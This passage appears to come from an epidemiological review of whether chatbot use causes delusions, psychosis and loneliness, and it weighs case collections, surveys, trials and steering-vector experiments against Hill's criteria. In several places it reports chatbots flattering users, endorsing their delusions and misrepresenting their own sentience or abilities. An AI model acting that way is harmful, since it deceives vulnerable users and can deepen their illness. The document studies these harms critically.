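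The largest ratios in the survey are the least useful for judging cause. Buck and Maheux asked people whether they agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them. In the elevated-risk group 17.0% agreed, compared with 3.1% in the low-risk group, an odds ratio of 6.3. But the screening questionnaire is designed to detect unusual beliefs and suspicions, and people who have them will tend to agree with a suspicious statement about AI. Buck and Maheux warn that the two measures may overlap. To the extent that they do, the odds ratio reflects the same suspicions measured twice.

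## Consistency across studies and specificity to chatbots

To judge consistency, Hill asked whether different people, in different places, circumstances and times, had repeatedly observed the same association. Repetition helps only if the studies have different faults. Suppose each study has a 30% chance of finding a harm that does not exist. If three studies have unrelated faults, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If they share one fault, as repeated studies of Hill's ulcer and hernia patients would, the chance stays at 30% however many studies are done.

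In surveys by Perlis and colleagues and by Buck and Maheux, the heaviest users of AI reported more symptoms. But both surveys recruited Americans online in 2025 and measured AI use and symptoms at the same time, so isolation or early illness could explain the association in both. Randomised trials have different faults, and their results are mixed. For delusions and suicide, the claim of consistent evidence rests mostly on collections of cases, which include no non-users for comparison.

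### The main collections of cases

The largest collection of accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. The group gathered the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew a user. Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 accounts (55.1%) described delusions. In 50 of the 102 (49.0%), the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

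The clinicians often disagreed about what they were reading. They gave the same rating for delusions in 70.8% of the accounts, but they would have agreed fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.52 for delusions, which implies chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement. It was only 0.35 for whether the account described a new mental illness, the judgement that matters most to the claim that chatbots make healthy people ill.

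Users' accounts also differed from those of relatives and friends. Among users, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of relatives and friends, whose form did not ask about psychiatric history. Yet these second-hand accounts suggested a new illness more often than first-hand ones, by 27.3 percentage points. Isolation was also 53.9 points more common in second-hand accounts, and the form used to collect them mentioned it twice. Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts as an early safety signal and draw no conclusion about cause.

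The other collections rely more on press reports. Researchers at King's College London, two of whom also worked on the 185 accounts, published a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. According to Augustin and colleagues, the review collected 20 cases from media reports and found recurring themes of spiritual awakening, conscious AI and romantic attachment.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles whose main type of evidence was recorded, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots and only one on a police or medical record. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation.

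Chung and colleagues also report that 57.4% of outcomes were deaths by suicide, but they counted articles rather than people. If ten newspapers cover one suicide, and one newspaper covers each of ten hospital admissions, half the articles describe a suicide, although only one of the eleven people died. Lawsuits probably add to this imbalance, since 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned a lawsuit.

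In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) describe their material as 35 reported instances in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use, but their table lists 35 publications. Eight of these describe particular patients or users, and most of the others are reviews, commentaries or evaluations of software. Ten of the 35 appeared before ChatGPT existed, including a 2005 experiment on long-term relationships with computers. One of the patients became paranoid after he poisoned himself by replacing his table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's bad advice. This is a serious harm, but it has little to do with chatbots agreeing with delusions. The synthesis is therefore much weaker evidence of a recurring pattern than 35 patients would be.

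### How the same people appear more than once

Some of the agreement between these collections comes from counting the same people again, most directly in the themes of the delusions. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, identified four recurring themes that closely resemble those of the King's College London group. But they took their cases from that group's appendix, which drew on outlets such as *The New York Times*, *Rolling Stone* and *Futurism*. Because both teams sorted the same stories, their agreement is no evidence that other patients would have the same delusions.

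Sources also give different case counts for the King's College London review. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, gives about 15, Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* gives 17, and the published version gives 20. A reader who finds all three could mistake one growing list for three separate studies.

The chat-log evidence also includes people who appear in other sources. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers recruited some of these users through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. Some had already appeared in prominent news stories. The researchers also interviewed many of the same users for a parallel study, so agreement between the interviews and the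 logs helps to confirm what happened to these users but adds no new cases.

| Collection | What it counts | Source of the cases | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet Psychiatry* review | 20 cases | Press reports | Tong and colleagues reused the group's cases |
| Morrin and colleagues | 185 accounts | Human Line Project's web form | May include some of the 19 users below |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 users | Survey, Human Line Project, journalists | Some users had appeared in the press |
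| Chung and colleagues | 71 articles on 36 cases | Google News | May share cases with the *Lancet Psychiatry* review |
| Abesadze and colleagues | 35 publications | PubMed and Google Scholar | Includes the two collections directly above |

The second column adds up to nearly 300 "cases", but nobody knows how many different people these are. The 19 users and the 36 press cases are each counted at least twice.

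Individual stories also recur across papers. Augustin and colleagues illustrate their account of delusions with press reports of a man whose chatbot found hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt and cast suspicion on his mother. Abesadze and colleagues' table lists what appears to be the same man's story as a "case-based clinical report", although the details came from newspapers. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), by Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, tests chatbots on scenarios taken from real cases. One scenario seems to be based on the same man, and another is based on the young man with the crossbow at Windsor Castle. The test scenarios in Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues' *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) involve romantic attachment and a sentient or god-like AI, two of the themes in the *Lancet Psychiatry* review. A chatbot's replies in such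 a test are new evidence about the chatbot, but the scenario's resemblance to the press cases adds no evidence, because the researchers built it that way.

### Evidence with different faults

The chat logs are valuable because they do not depend on anyone's memory. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and every user received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities. These findings support users' and relatives' accounts of how the chatbots behaved, but they are much weaker evidence about how that behaviour affected the users. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion and had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so chatbots might flatter people who stay well just as often.

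Case reports from clinics avoid another weakness of press stories because a doctor has examined the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to a London emergency department. His chatbot had appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

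In all of these reports, a chatbot endorsed the patient's beliefs, but something else was also wrong. The man's mania was substance-induced. The girl had a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia. Abesadze and colleagues' table includes a 26-year-old woman who was taking stimulants and had barely slept for two nights, and a 41-year-old man with a history of substance-induced psychosis. A chatbot could still have been a component cause in each case, but drugs and lost sleep also recur in these reports, and both are better established as causes of psychosis than chatbots are. Doctors are also more likely to write up a case if it involves a chatbot, so clinical reports have the same selection problem as press reports, even though their diagnoses are better.

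Geographical variety is also limited. About 69% of the 185 accounts came from North America, Chung and colleagues searched only for articles in English and French, and Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs in other languages. The Danish health records are a useful exception, although staff there had also seen the news coverage.

### Specificity and negative controls

An association is specific when the excess is confined to a particular exposure and a particular illness, as it was among the nickel refiners. Epidemiologists long regarded specificity as one of Hill's weakest considerations. Smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease, emphysema and many other illnesses, and their number does not weaken the evidence for any one of them. Likewise, the variety of harms that people attribute to chatbots is no reason to doubt any one of them, though each needs its own evidence.

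Negative controls keep the useful part of Hill's specificity consideration, which is that a causal explanation should predict where an association will be absent as well as where it will appear. Suppose another solitary activity attracts the same people as chatbots but involves no conversation. If agreeable conversation causes delusions, that activity should have a weaker association with them than chatbot use does. If loneliness is the cause, the association should be similar.

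The control in this example is an exposure, but a control can also be an outcome, like the head lice in Shimonovich and colleagues' example. In either case, the suspected bias must affect a good control about as much as it affects the association under study, and the suspected causal mechanism must not affect the control at all. Hair colour would not help detect bias from loneliness, because loneliness does not change it.

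### Technology in delusions without chatbots

Technology appeared in delusions long before chatbots existed. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces such delusions to 1810, when a physician described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after the spread of radio and television.

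The largest recent study in their review covers 228 adults treated for psychosis at an American clinic between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 with delusions, 104 (51.7%) had delusions about technology. The odds of having such delusions rose by about 15% a year (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). At that rate, the odds would roughly triple over eight years, although the confidence interval is consistent with anything from almost no change to a nearly ninefold increase. Most of that period was before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

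People can also have such delusions without using the technology. Bokhari and colleagues cite patients who had delusions about the internet although they had no experience of it. Mason and colleagues (2014) observed in *Ever-present threats from information technology* that almost all reported patients with internet delusions were relatively unfamiliar with the technology. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients at Vanderbilt who had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. A delusion about AI is therefore poor evidence that AI caused it. Psychiatrists use the term pathoplasticity for the idea that culture shapes the content of an illness that has other causes. Bokhari and colleagues concede that the idea is hard to refute, because its supporters can count any new technology that appears in delusions as confirmation.

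The type of delusion may be more informative than its subject. In American hospital records from 1913 to 1999, which Bokhari and colleagues also cite, 78 of 102 cases (76.5%) involved persecutory delusions. Among the 102 accounts with delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 56.9% involved grandiose beliefs and 34.3% persecutory ones. One would expect more grandiosity if flattery from chatbots were shaping the delusions. But a person who feels persecuted, perhaps by the technology itself, may be less willing to describe the experience on a website. Comparing how common grandiose and persecutory delusions are among consecutive clinic patients, with and without heavy chatbot use, would avoid that problem.

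### Other media and differences between products

People who use chatbots heavily often use other media heavily too, and any of these could disturb sleep or replace company. Case reports alone do little to separate the effects of chatbots from those of other media, because similar reports exist for social media. Yang and Crespi (2025), in *I tweet, therefore I am*, found 13 papers on social media and psychosis, mostly case studies, including seven of patients with paranoia or persecutory delusions related to the internet or social media. The evidence that chatbots differ from other media is slightly better for depression, since adjusting for social media use did not change the association in Perlis and colleagues' survey. The Human Line Project's form for relatives did not ask about games, search engines or social media, so those accounts cannot help distinguish the effects of chatbots from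 those of other media.

Differences between chatbots would be another kind of specificity. If a particular product's design causes harm, that product should feature in more reports than its popularity would predict. People named ChatGPT in 68.1% of the 185 accounts, and it appeared in 71.8% of Chung and colleagues' articles. Morrin and colleagues suggest that its prominence may reflect market share. The relevant comparison is:

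*reporting ratio = product's share of harm reports ÷ product's share of use*

If ChatGPT makes up 68% of use, the ratio of its share of the accounts to its share of use is 1, and its design isn't needed to explain how often it appears. Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, featured in 8.1% of the accounts. If it made up 2% of use, a figure invented for illustration, its ratio would be about 4. The best measure of use would be hours of personal conversation, because someone who asks for one recipe a week has very little of the relevant exposure. Companies could calculate those hours from their own records.

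The numerator has problems too. The form for relatives had tick-boxes only for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, so anyone reporting Claude or Gemini had to write it in. Chung and colleagues' search terms named only ChatGPT and Character.AI. Even an accurate reporting ratio could reflect differences between the products' users instead of the products themselves. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, whereas most of those about ChatGPT concerned adults. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare products among users of the same age and with similar psychiatric histories.

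### A negative-control study

The comparison of patients and healthy people in the previous section could include a negative control. The main exposure would be weekly hours of personal conversation with a chatbot in the three months before the first symptoms, and the negative-control exposure would be weekly hours of single-player video games in the same months. Games also attract people who are isolated and awake at night, but they do not endorse a player's beliefs. The outcome would be a first episode of psychosis, diagnosed by an interviewer who knew nothing about either habit.

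If isolation and lack of sleep distorted both associations equally, and games had no effect of their own, dividing one odds ratio by the other would remove the distortion:

*effect of chatbot conversation ≈ odds ratio for chatbots ÷ odds ratio for games*

Suppose the odds ratio is 2.4 for chatbots and 2.0 for games. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimated effect of only 1.2, and most of the association probably comes from the traits of people who spend long hours alone with a screen. If the odds ratio for games is instead 1.1, the estimated effect is about 2.2, and those traits explain little of the association.

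Neither assumption is entirely safe. If games bring on psychosis by keeping people awake, the division would also remove any harm that chatbots do through lost sleep, leaving only the effect of the conversation. More seriously, people in early psychosis may turn to chatbots for answers but have no such reason to play games, which would make the estimate too high. Researchers could therefore add a second control, the number of web searches about the same worries, although search engines increasingly return AI-written answers. They should also take the hours from exported chat histories and console records, because patients and families who have read about "AI psychosis" will remember the conversations better than the games.

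## Temporal order of illness and chatbot use

The study proposed above would count hours of use in the three months before the first symptoms, so researchers would need to date those symptoms. This is hard for psychosis, and an error can invalidate the causal claim. A weak or implausible association may still be causal, but conversations that took place after the illness began cannot have caused it.

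Chatbot use can have caused an illness only if it came before the first symptom. To have made an existing illness worse, it need only have come before the worsening, so earlier symptoms do not count against that claim. Use that began well before a diagnosis may still have begun after the illness did.

### The prodrome

Many people who develop psychosis first go through a prodrome, a period of milder changes such as poor sleep, low mood, withdrawal and passing suspicions. In *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025) searched the health records of 1,545 people in south London who had a first episode of psychosis. They counted back from six months before the recorded onset, because diagnosis is often late and symptoms in those last months may be part of the psychosis itself. On average, the first psychotic symptom appeared in the notes about 18 months before that point,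 and the first sign of any kind about 22 months before it (median 15). With the six months added back, the median time from first recorded sign to recorded onset was about 21 months.

If the same median applied to patients whose recorded onset was in August 2024, half of them would have had a first sign before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a patient in that half started using ChatGPT in 2023 and used it increasingly until the breakdown, the use would seem to have come before the illness.

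The median may be different for other patients, because Inns and colleagues could include only people with mental health records from well before the episode, about a third of the total. They also cite a pooled estimate that 78% of patients have a prodrome, but the individual studies' estimates range from 22% to 100%. In *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders*, Arribas, Oliver and colleagues (2024) used records from the same hospitals and the same six-month cut-off. They found median prodromes of 24 months for psychotic disorders, 26 for bipolar disorder and 18 for depression. Symptoms became more frequent as the diagnosis approached, so chatbot use would probably rise over the same months even if it did no harm.

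Clinicians seldom see the prodrome while it is happening. In Inns and colleagues' study, the local service for people at high risk of psychosis had accepted only 7.7% of patients before their first episode. *Pathways to mental health services for young people*, a systematic review, found median delays of 8 to 70 weeks between the first symptoms of psychosis and appropriate care. A study that dates the illness from a hospital admission will therefore count some chatbot use during the psychosis as use before it.

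### Protopathic bias

Drug researchers face a similar problem, which they call protopathic bias. It arises when patients take a drug for the early symptoms of an undiagnosed disease, and the drug then appears to cause the disease. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* gives the example of painkillers, which are strongly associated with advanced prostate cancer, especially when men have taken them for only a short time. The cancer leads men to take painkillers, rather than the reverse, because it tends to spread to the bones and they treat the pain before they learn its cause. Similarly, a person in the prodrome may ask a chatbot why the world has begun to feel strange, and the chatbot may then appear to have caused the illness.

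One remedy is to leave out the first year of painkiller use. This removes little of any real effect if a drug would need years to cause a tumour. For chatbots, researchers would have to ignore roughly the last two years of use before a diagnosis. But many of the reported delusions developed over weeks or months of conversation, so this would remove any real effect along with the bias.

*Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* suggests restricting the exposed group to people who took the drug for an unrelated reason. For chatbots, this group could be employees who started using one because their company installed it. The same review describes statistical adjustment as useless against protopathic bias because this bias is not a form of confounding. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers who had measured early symptoms before chatbot use began could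 compare users and non-users with the same symptoms. However, they rarely have such measurements.

Changes in chatbot use after a diagnosis can also help show whether the illness led to the use. *Enhancing antidepressant safety surveillance* compares the number of prescriptions in the 12 weeks before a suspected side effect with the number in the 12 weeks after. A rise afterwards suggests that doctors are prescribing the drug to treat the supposed side effect. Researchers could compare chatbot use before and after a diagnosis in the same way, using chat histories. But a hospital stay may interrupt a patient's chatbot use, so the lack of a rise would be only weak evidence that the illness didn't lead to the use.

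### Loneliness and companionship over a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly gives better evidence of whether illness or chatbot use came first than surveying them once. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia over 12 months. Participants received four surveys, four months apart, and 979 of the 2,149 completed all of them, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, 26% to 30% of people had used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking company.

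People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. Increased use, in turn, predicted more isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbots affect passing feelings more than a person's stable self-image. That is a reasonable explanation for the different results, but the evidence of harm then depends on a single question about isolation, in an analysis that Folk and Dunn call exploratory.

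*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, found less sign of lasting harm. People who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower well-being at a single point in time, but this association did not hold over time.

### Cross-lagged models

The usual way to analyse repeated surveys like these is a cross-lagged panel model. In its simplest form it is a pair of equations:

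*loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + error*

*use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + error*

In the first equation, *b* is above zero if, among people who were equally lonely in the earlier survey, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in the later one. In the second, *d* is above zero if, among people who had used chatbots equally, the lonelier ones went on to use them more. If both are above zero, loneliness and chatbot use appear to increase each other.

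The model can give badly wrong results if people differ in lasting ways. Suppose that loneliness and chatbot use don't affect each other, but some people are by temperament both lonelier and keener on chatbots. If this trait accounts for half the variation in each measure and the rest is random fluctuation, the model gives a value of 0.33 for both *b* and *d* instead of zero. This happens because one survey is an imperfect measure of how lonely a person usually is. Someone who had a good week but spends hours a day with a chatbot is probably lonelier in general than their answer suggests. Their chatbot use therefore helps to predict their next answer without affecting it.

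A random-intercept cross-lagged model removes this error by estimating each person's own average. It tests whether someone who used a chatbot more than they usually do became lonelier than they usually are. In the example, it would correctly find no effect. The model needs at least three surveys, and it accounts only for differences between people that stay the same over time. A divorce between two surveys could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn asked about such events, and Hedrih reports that a major life event did not predict more chatbot use.

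The same weakness affects *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which compared changes in the social media posts of AI companion users with changes in the posts of similar people. This method, difference-in-differences, also controls for stable differences between the groups. Users' posts came to express more loneliness, suicidal thinking and grief. If some users had turned to a companion after a death, the death could explain all three changes.

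### Sustained companionship and problematic use

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second (β = −0.03, p = 0.509), although according to the paper's subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being". Here β is the difference in well-being, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more use.

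In the second survey, Zhang and colleagues measured both use and well-being, and heavier use was associated with lower well-being (β = −0.08, p = 0.025). They multiplied this coefficient by the one linking earlier use to later use (0.42) to get an indirect effect of −0.03. Earlier use came before later use, but later use and well-being were measured at the same time, so their association could equally mean that unhappy people spend more time with AI companions. The model had no path from well-being to later use, so it could not detect this.

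Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the association to lost human company, but they measured time spent with other people only in the second survey. They also simulated use in the months between surveys as a weighted average of the two measurements. The association weakened as they gave more weight to the first measurement, as one would expect if much of it came from measuring use and well-being at the same time. Dropout is another problem because heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, though Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this.

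The order is clearer for people's reasons for using AI. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed 114 adults who reported their motives in August 2024. A year later, they answered questions about problematic use, which is use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. In an ordinary regression adjusted for age, education and earlier mental health, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a motive scored, on average, between 0.20 points (using AI as a tool) and 0.33 points (social motives) higher on a five-point scale of problematic use. For all motives combined, the difference was 0.37 points.

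However, Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in 2025. People with strong motives in 2024 may already have had the problem then, so the motives may not have been an early sign of it. The two measures also overlap, because one motive is using AI to escape stress and the questionnaire on problematic use covers turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Few participants had a serious problem, with only seven scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

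Problematic use in 2025 correlated with loneliness in 2025 (r = 0.29) but hardly at all with loneliness in 2024 (r = 0.03). This weakly supports the idea that problematic use makes people lonely. With only 114 people, the true correlation with loneliness in 2024 could be as high as about 0.2. A recent spell of loneliness could also have led to the problematic use.

### When mood is both a result and a cause of use

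If a week of heavy use lowers a person's mood, and low mood leads to more use the next week, ordinary statistical adjustment fails even when researchers have measured everything at the right time. Such a loop is plausible, and some models of delusions include a similar one, in which the user and chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs.

In an invented example, 1,000 people use a chatbot heavily in week 1 and 1,000 otherwise similar people use it lightly. Heavy use in week 1 lowers some people's mood, which raises their risk of later depression. Heavy use in week 2 does no further harm.

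| Use in week 1 | Mood after week 1 | People | Heavy use in week 2 | Light use in week 2 | Risk of later depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Low | 600 | 450 | 150 | 40% |
| Heavy | Normal | 400 | 100 | 300 | 10% |
| Light | Low | 200 | 150 | 50 | 40% |
| Light | Normal | 800 | 200 | 600 | 10% |

If everyone used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, 60% would have low mood after the first week, and the risk of depression would be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. If everyone used it lightly, the risk would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. The true effect is the difference, 12 percentage points.

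The risk is 34.5% among the 550 people with two weeks of heavy use and 12.3% among the 650 with two weeks of light use. This 22-point difference overstates the harm from heavy use, because low mood itself made people use the chatbot more in week 2. Adjusting for mood reduces the difference to zero. Heavy and light users with the same mood have the same risk, because all the harm in this example comes through mood.

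G-methods are techniques for this situation. One of them, the g-formula, gave the 28% and 16%. The analyst estimates the risk for each mood, then averages those risks over the moods people would have had under each pattern of use.

Another method, inverse probability weighting, gives each person a weight of 1 divided by the probability that they would use the chatbot as much as they did, given their mood and earlier use. Of the people who used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, 450 had low mood and a 75% chance of heavy use in week 2, so each counts as 1.33 people, or 600 in total. The other 100 had normal mood and a 25% chance, so each counts as four people, or 400 in total. In the weighted group, 60% have low mood, the same share as if everyone had used the chatbot heavily, and the risk is again 28%.

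G-methods work only if researchers have measured everything that influences both later use and the illness, at every step. If lost sleep drives both and nobody recorded it, the estimate will be wrong. Surveys four or twelve months apart are also too infrequent to capture a loop that may take only days.

### Time-stamped chat logs

Chat logs record timing much more precisely than surveys. A researcher can see whether the user or the chatbot first brought up an idea, and whether the chatbot agreed before or after the user became certain of it. But a log starts with the first message, and a user who types a suspicion in March may have had it since January. Logs can also omit other possible causes. For example, a woman seen at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who tried to reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, had gone days without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant,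 which a log might not show.

Researchers can tell from a message sent at 4 a.m. that the user was awake, but not whether the conversation was keeping them up or they had turned to it because they could not sleep. Nor can researchers assume that a user slept on a night without messages. Suh and colleagues think that researchers can often infer the purpose of use from logs, but may have to ask users about their motives.

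*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a planned study by UCSF and Stanford University that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Sarma, one of the psychiatrists involved, hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert parents. But such markers would not show whether the conversations or the illness came first.

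### Linking logs, sleep and interviews

A study of whether chatbot use or illness came first would have to start before the first episode of psychosis. Researchers could recruit 1,000 people from clinics for those at high risk of psychosis and follow them for two years. Participants would export their complete chat histories, including conversations from before they joined, and wear a device that estimates their sleep each night. Once a month, a clinician who had not seen the chat histories would interview each participant and someone close to them, and date every new or worsening symptom as closely as possible.

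The researchers could then use g-methods to compare people who had the same symptoms, sleep and chatbot use up to a given week but differed in their chatbot use the following week. If heavy use worsens psychosis, symptoms should increase more in the heavier users over the next few weeks. If heavy use is only a sign of illness, lost sleep or new suspicions should appear before the extra use, and the extra use should not predict further worsening. The researchers could also use the sleep records to check whether people lost sleep before their long conversations or only afterward.

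Because these participants would already have some symptoms, the study could test whether chatbots worsen or hasten psychosis, but not whether they cause it in healthy people. Testing that would take a far larger group. At the pooled rate that Jongsma and colleagues found, researchers who followed 100,000 people for two years could expect only about 53 first episodes, and they could not interview all 100,000 every month.

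## Whether more exposure brings more harm

If chatbots cause harm, people who use them more should usually come to more harm. Hill called this pattern a biological gradient. His example was the rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked a day. He thought this steady rise added "a very great deal" to the simpler finding that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. If light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, the evidence would have been weaker but not worthless, since a cause can act in more complicated ways.

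Lonelier people may chat with chatbots for longer whether or not it harms them, so loneliness could produce a gradient in which heavier users have worse mental health. Such a gradient is therefore much weaker evidence of harm for chatbots than for cigarettes, unless someone other than the user decides how much they use the chatbot.

### What counts as a dose

Hill warned that investigators often struggle to find a satisfactory measure of exposure. The number of cigarettes smoked is a convenient measure because one cigarette is much like another. Hours of chatbot use vary much more, since one may be spent on a spreadsheet and another on whether the neighbours are spies. There are at least six ways to measure exposure to chatbots, and each suits some suspected harms better than others.

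| Measure of dose | Harm for which it might matter most |
|---|---|
| Minutes a day | Lost sleep and less time with other people |
| Number of messages | A false belief that grows with each agreeable reply |
| Length of one conversation | Any harm that becomes likelier if safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on |
| Months of use | Attachment, or losing the habit of asking other people |
| Emotional content | Reliance on the chatbot for comfort |
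| Strength of a design trait, such as warmth | Attachment, or misplaced trust in what the chatbot says |

Someone who chats for 20 minutes a day for a year and someone who chats for 12 hours a day for ten days both spend about 120 hours with a chatbot, but only the second is likely to go without sleep. A study that recorded total hours would treat them as equally exposed.

Not all the published gradients point towards harm. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who sent a chatbot more messages had a larger fall in loneliness (p = 0.046), while the length of their messages made no detectable difference. But the participants chose how many messages to send, and people who found the chatbot comforting would naturally have kept writing. The gradient is therefore weak evidence of benefit, just as a similar gradient towards harm would be weak evidence of harm.

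The harm from chatbots may depend more on how long a person has been using them than on how many minutes a day they use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the shorter one. The reduction was larger among people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used AI. However, the trial randomized only the length of the break. Participants reported their own daily minutes and account age, and people who adopted ChatGPT early may differ from later users. The trial also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so it could not compare light users with heavy ones.

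### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known evidence that heavier use goes with worse outcomes comes from a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomised 981 adults to nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three types of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

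Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported small effects of both, but the October 2025 revision supersedes those results. In every condition, however, people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it.

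This finding is observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Random assignment gave the text group and the voice groups about the same share of lonely people at the start. The trial did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so the heavy users may have been lonelier than the light users before it began, or something may have upset them in the second week. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang said that further research would have to establish whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness. The year-long surveys in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* suggest that both may happen. Emotional dependence is also hard to separate from heavy use, because people who depend on a chatbot will use it a lot almost by definition.

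Researchers can learn about the effect of time spent without fixing everyone's minutes. They could send daily reminders to a random half of the participants and then calculate:

*effect of one extra minute = difference in loneliness between the halves ÷ difference in average minutes*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reminders increase use by 10 minutes a day and loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations. If they affect loneliness only by increasing use, each extra daily minute raises loneliness by 0.005 standard deviations, at least among people who respond to reminders.

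Even a reliable gradient from the OpenAI and MIT trial would cover only low doses. Participants' average daily use ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, with a mean of 5.32. Over 28 days, that is about two and a half hours for the average participant and 13 hours for the heaviest user. The father who became convinced that his formulas could alter reality had talked with his chatbot for more than 300 hours. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so if all nine versions had increased loneliness equally, Fang and colleagues would have found no difference between them.

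### Randomising a chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, based largely at the UK government's AI Security Institute, assigned a different kind of dose. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), they varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At the strong end, it joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and disclosed more about itself over time. At the weak end, it was cold and formal.

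They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

*steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector*

The number λ (lambda) sets the vector's strength. A positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes it less so, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. Kirk and colleagues found the vector using nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached replies more likely. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify.

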